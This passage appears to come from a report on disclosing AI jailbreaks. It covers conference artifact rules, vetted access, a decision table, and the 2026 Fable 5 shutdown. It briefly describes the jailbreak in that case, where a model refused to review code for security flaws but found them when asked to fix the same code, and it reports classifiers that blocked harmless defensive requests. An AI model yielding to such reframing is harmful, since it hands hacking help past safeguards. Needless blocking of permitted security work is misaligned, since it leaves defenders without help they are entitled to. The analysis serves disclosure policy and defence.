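USENIX Security, a leading security conference, lets researchers withhold an attack but requires them to explain why. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the August 2027 conference, requires every submission to have an "Open Science" appendix. In it, authors list the paper's artifacts (its code, data, models and other supporting material) and explain how to get them or why they cannot provide them.

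The organisers accept "adversarial risk" as a reason not to make an artifact public, but they still ask the authors to share it with reviewers if at all possible. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may see it, and they must keep it confidential. If a secrecy agreement prevents this, the authors must say so. A finder who accepted a developer's bounty may therefore be unable to show reviewers her evidence. For artifacts that can be public, acceptance depends on the authors releasing them.

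USENIX set similar rules for the 2026 conference but specified that it would reject papers whose authors neither shared their artifacts nor gave a satisfactory reason for withholding them. It named exploits for undisclosed software flaws as a possible exception, but still expected authors to share the rest of their material. For a jailbreak, that would mean withholding the working prompts and publishing the test software and grading code.

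For 2027, the conference strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, although the committee can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. It has also stopped accepting replication papers, which removes one place to publish an independent check of someone else's attack.

USENIX also lets authors request an embargo. It normally publishes papers from the first round of submissions soon after their final deadline of 14 January 2027, but it will hold an embargoed paper until the conference opens on 11 August. That gives a developer almost seven more months. Authors may still post the paper online or disclose the flaw at any time, so the embargo cannot replace an agreement with the developer.

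The ACM's CCS, another large security conference, refers authors to USENIX's 2026 ethics guidelines and has its own sections on ethics and open science. Machine-learning conferences set their own rules, which can change from year to year. A finder who plans to submit to one should read its current call for papers before promising a developer that the code will stay private, since the conference may expect her to share it.

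### Vetted access and private sharing

Under vetted access, the finder publishes a limited account and gives the withheld material to people with a legitimate need for it. The Icaro Lab team did this for a later attack, described in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026). They withheld the prompts, gave what they considered enough detail for "qualified professionals", and offered controlled access case by case. Barton-Cooper asks applicants for their name, organisation and intended use, and limits access to safety institutes and affected developers.

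His restriction keeps the number of copies small but leaves out university researchers who build defences. A wider scheme would help more people but make a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients and 39% with 50. A finder can avoid sending copies by testing other people's defences herself and returning only the scores. This takes time, and the other researchers have to trust her results, but she can let one independent reviewer watch the tests.

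Case-by-case decisions also give the finder power over her critics. She could refuse or ignore requests from researchers who doubt her results. A neutral host would be fairer. The independent body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks and securely hold shared collections of attacks so that companies could train their classifiers on them. It would also publish statistics on how often each model fails and how quickly its developer responds.

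Until such a body exists, government institutes are the best recipients for the most dangerous material. Their staff can repeat the attack and test it on several companies' models, and they have less reason than a developer to play down the result. Sharing with an institute does not guarantee that anyone fixes the flaw, and a finder may have good reasons not to give a hacking technique to a government that does its own hacking. FLARE-AI could eventually make it easier to share privately with many parties, but the demonstration version sends reports to only a few organisations, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026).

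Transluce sometimes withholds material for a different reason. It aims to give representative, reproducible examples of each flaw, but it may keep back some attack prompts so that it can verify the fix later. A developer that had every prompt could block exactly those and appear to have solved the problem. Transluce thus uses some secrecy to hold developers to account, whereas critics usually complain that secrecy lets developers avoid accountability.

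### The case against restriction

Critics of restriction argue that secrecy mostly protects vendors. A developer that faces no publicity may decide that a flaw isn't worth fixing. The poetry team heard back from one of nine companies, and Barton-Cooper got an automated reply to evidence about a chemical weapon. In April 2026 the security company LayerX found an easy way to get Claude to attack computer networks. It told Anthropic, but The Irish Times reported that the loophole was still open weeks later.

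These cases are good evidence that private reports alone are not enough. They are weaker evidence for publishing prompts, because a finder can embarrass a developer without them by publishing the date she reported the flaw, the attack's success rate and the lack of a reply. Publicity may also fail to produce a fix. Anthropic had a reason to leave LayerX's loophole open whether or not it was public, because closing it could have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own networks. Full publication is easier to justify when a developer denies that the flaw exists and only a public demonstration could prove it. Even then, the finder can often demonstrate the flaw with a harmless request.

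Critics also say that attackers will learn of the attack anyway. Some jailbreaks do circulate widely, and people working independently sometimes reach similar ideas. But The Irish Times also reports that some people hoard new jailbreaks so that companies won't block them. The few people who have a hoarded jailbreak have a strong reason not to share it, and publishing it would give it to everyone else. Publication would also alert the developer, but a private report would do that without spreading the jailbreak.

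Another objection is that anyone stopped by a hosted model can switch to one with public weights. The head of an AI security company told the newspaper that removing such a model's safeguards had been very complicated a year earlier, but that now "you can just do it from your phone". The objection is strong only if the public model is about as useful for the task.

Despite these replies, restriction still has one drawback, which is that unvetted people, such as independent researchers and small companies, have to take the finder's claims on trust and may deploy a model without being able to test it properly. The finder should therefore withhold specific items for stated reasons and set a date for reviewing each one. Transluce will generally publish a serious flaw in a public system within 60 days of telling the developer, though it may withhold details that would mainly help attackers. It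 allows longer only by mutual agreement and if the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem.

### A decision table

The recommendations in the table below are the author's judgement, based on the skill barrier, the harm and whether a fix is available. "Easy" means that a novice with a current AI agent can rebuild the attack from the general idea within about a day. "Hard" means that practised engineers with the same agent still fail after several weeks. For attacks in between, the finder should use the "easy" row if the harm is severe and the "hard" row if it is limited.

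In the table, harm means the harm that publication would add, so it is limited if attackers already have equally good alternatives. It is severe if misuse could kill many people or cause widespread damage. A fix counts only if reworded versions of the attack fail on every affected model. In every case, the finder reports privately first. If the idea is already circulating, she can publish a warning that explains it, even where the recommendation is to withhold it.

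| Rebuilding from the idea | Added harm | Fix | What to publish | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Limited | Yes | Everything, once the fix is in place | Nothing |
| Easy | Limited | No | Everything after the notice period, with advice for users | Nothing |
| Easy | Severe | Yes | Results by model, developers' responses and the general idea | Prompts and harmful answers, except for vetted researchers |
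| Easy | Severe | No | The flaw's effects, the models tested and developers' responses | The idea and anything that reveals it, except for affected developers and government institutes |
| Hard | Limited | Yes | Everything, once the fix is in place | Nothing |
| Hard | Limited | No | The method and code, after the notice period | Inputs that still work on commercial systems |
| Hard | Severe | Yes | Results and the method | Code, until tests show that other models resist it too |
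| Hard | Severe | No | Results, and the general idea if defenders can act on it | Code, working inputs and key engineering details, with a new agent test every three months |

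## How a disputed report was handled in the Claude Fable 5 case

Choosing what to publish is much harder when the finder, the developer and the government disagree about how much harm an attack adds. In June 2026, the US government forced a model offline over a jailbreak that the model's developer considered trivial. According to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, this was the first time the government used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

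### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners because of its hacking abilities. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that by design blocked many harmless security requests along with the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that company, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 apparently did not count as universal. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

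Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but would identify flaws if asked to fix the same code. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because the government asked.

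Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the directive also covered the company's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

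### What each side said about the report

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a "highly credible" partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. By his account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and the government acted reluctantly. Sacks called the demand "a reasonable safety request" (Reece, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by taking the report seriously and pausing access.

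A more serious claim was that a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. According to Nolan, the news site Semafor reported that the government suspected this, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with it. Evidence of real use would have been a strong reason both to act within hours and to tell Anthropic, which could have searched its records for the accounts involved.

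That evening, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the directive. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which makes the finding somewhat more serious than the first statement suggested. But Anthropic found that all the other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

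Anthropic privately shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a disclosure expert, who was apparently the only outside expert to read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. Some of the work took several manual steps. She thought the government's response was out of proportion because people who defend software need this kind of help every day.

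Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that an official nevertheless dismissed her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics are irrelevant to whether she described the report accurately, but a reviewer chosen by the developer was unlikely to persuade officials who already distrusted the company.

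About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi, could review code in a similar way. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, so their letter is weak evidence of what Amazon found, though it is good evidence of what other models can do.

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether hostility to the company had influenced the decision, according to CyberScoop. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The public evidence cannot settle whether the decision was politically motivated, but the suspicion shows why officials needed technical grounds that outsiders could check.

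### Why an easy jailbreak alarmed one side and not the other

The government saw the simple request as an easy way past the safeguards of an exceptionally capable model. Anyone with an account can use a jailbreak that takes no skill. Anthropic replied that the same request gave attackers no uplift, because they could get the same help from a weaker model without a jailbreak. If equally good help is available elsewhere, the jailbreak adds no harm, however many people use it.

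Testing other models is a good check on uplift, and Anthropic's results are strong evidence that finding the flaws described in Amazon's report did not require Fable 5. Anthropic named the models, but outsiders would also need Amazon's code and prompts to repeat the comparison.

If the test code is easy, every model will pass, and the comparison will not show whether the same request could get Fable 5 to find flaws that weaker models miss. Publicly known flaws are especially unsuitable for this test because they may have appeared in a model's training data. An official told Axios that the government did not consider other models a threat because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos. This suggests that officials were worried about what else the jailbreak might unlock, which is a better argument than the flaws in the report.

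A harder test could have addressed that worry. Suppose evaluators collected 30 unpublished flaws that Mythos 5 can find but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 cannot, and tried the reported technique on Fable 5. Even a few successes would show real uplift. If Fable 5 found none of the 30, its true success rate on similar flaws would be below about 10%, at 95% confidence. The evaluators would have to warn the software's maintainers and keep the flaws secret until the maintainers had fixed them.

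Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and Kahn noted that it had not unlocked Mythos's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack. Both are fair readings of the report, but neither account describes a test on harder code, so greater uplift remained possible.

Because the technique was so simple, Moussouris could hardly explain why she thought it harmless without revealing it, and by 15 June it was in a headline. Fable 5 was offline at the time, so nobody could use the technique on it. If the model had still been running, her explanation would have given every reader a way past that safeguard before Anthropic had blocked it.

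### How Fable 5 returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks reached an impasse two days later. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

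Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only that specific technique, not reworded versions of it. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. Someone repeating Amazon's test might therefore still get the flaws from Opus 4.8. The classifier is useful mainly if the technique could have unlocked more of Fable 5's abilities than the report showed.

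Anthropic acknowledged that, with the fix, the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The first prediction looks too strong, at least for the exact technique, but Anthropic's account supports the second. She pointed out in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence.

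Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department had issued the directive. If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that were in place when it issued the directive.

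### Pliny's separate claim

Soon after the launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what were supposedly the model's internal instructions. In a brief post, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) also treated the restriction on cyberattacks as broken.

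Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information available elsewhere. A wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material by getting past the safeguards.

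Outsiders could not check most of this. A screenshot does not prove which model wrote an answer, and only Anthropic has the records. Because Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, a user could honestly mistake an Opus answer for one from Fable 5, although Anthropic did not say this had happened. Anyone testing Fable 5 should therefore record which model answered each request. An independent specialist would also have needed the complete answers Pliny obtained to judge whether they were harmless.

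The dispute was partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic said a true jailbreak had to get past its core safeguards and also give meaningful help with something dangerous. Pliny could have found a jailbreak in the usual, broader sense that gave attackers no such help.

### Checks that would have helped

Four fairly simple checks would have made the argument over Amazon's report easier to resolve.

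| Check | What happened in June | What it could have settled |
|---|---|---|
| A written report | The government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the directive did not specify its concern | Whether both sides were discussing the same technique |
| Independent reproduction | Anthropic chose a reviewer whom officials distrusted | Whether the technique worked, how often, and how much skill it took |
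| A test on comparable models | Anthropic ran one itself | Whether attackers gained anything new |
| An agreed severity scale | None existed | Which factor the two sides disagreed about |

The reproduction and the comparison could probably have begun the same day, since the technique was simple and the comparison models were available. Moussouris wrote that Amazon's researchers had tested an Opus model as well as Fable 5 and Mythos, so their report may already have contained part of the comparison. It isn't publicly known whether Jassy mentioned this to Bessent. A finder reporting to a government should put comparison results on the first page, because an official who hears only that a powerful model was easy to jailbreak may assume the risk is severe.

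The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic drafted later, would not have produced agreement by itself. Officials would probably have disputed the score for capability gain, but they would then have been arguing about something evaluators could test.

Officials may have felt they could not wait for tests. If an easy jailbreak really had released Mythos's full abilities, attackers could have done great damage over a weekend. To allow for that risk, Anthropic could have blocked a wide range of code-repair requests for 48 hours while CAISI ran the comparison, and agreed to withdraw the model if the results were bad. This would have inconvenienced many programmers, but far less than 19 days without the model.

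### Proposals for a standing process

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. The two agencies would reproduce each attack, test it on other models, assess it, inform the rest of the government and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

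The government would then match its response to the severity. From mildest to strongest, its options would be patching the particular jailbreak, changing the safeguards more broadly, restricting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their security. In June the government went almost directly to cutting off public access.

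The proposal would provide most of the missing checks, but it sets no deadlines and gives developers no way to appeal. Letting the government authorise disclosure could also leave a finder waiting indefinitely. The independent body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would instead notify the affected developers and relevant government entities at the same time, under a limited embargo. Officials and Anthropic would then have had the same information from the start, though the government could still have acted before the embargo ended.

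The legal basis for restricting a model also needs to be clearer. According to A&O Shearman, an executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing and stated that its AI model provisions did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department relied on export controls instead. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because the rules it cited were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Unpredictable restrictions could also discourage disclosure. If a private report can lead to a model being taken offline within a day, developers have a reason to share less with the government, and competitors have a reason to exaggerate minor findings.

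Anthropic has since opened its reporting programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5, promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and said it would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. The June executive order had called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes it as a voluntary partnership between companies, the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War. According to SecurityWeek, it was already receiving and sorting reports at launch. Gold Eagle is meant to find and fix flaws in ordinary software, so it does not replace a process for assessing jailbreaks.

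In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so finders could not tell whether or how it dealt with jailbreaks reported after a launch. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after AI incidents.
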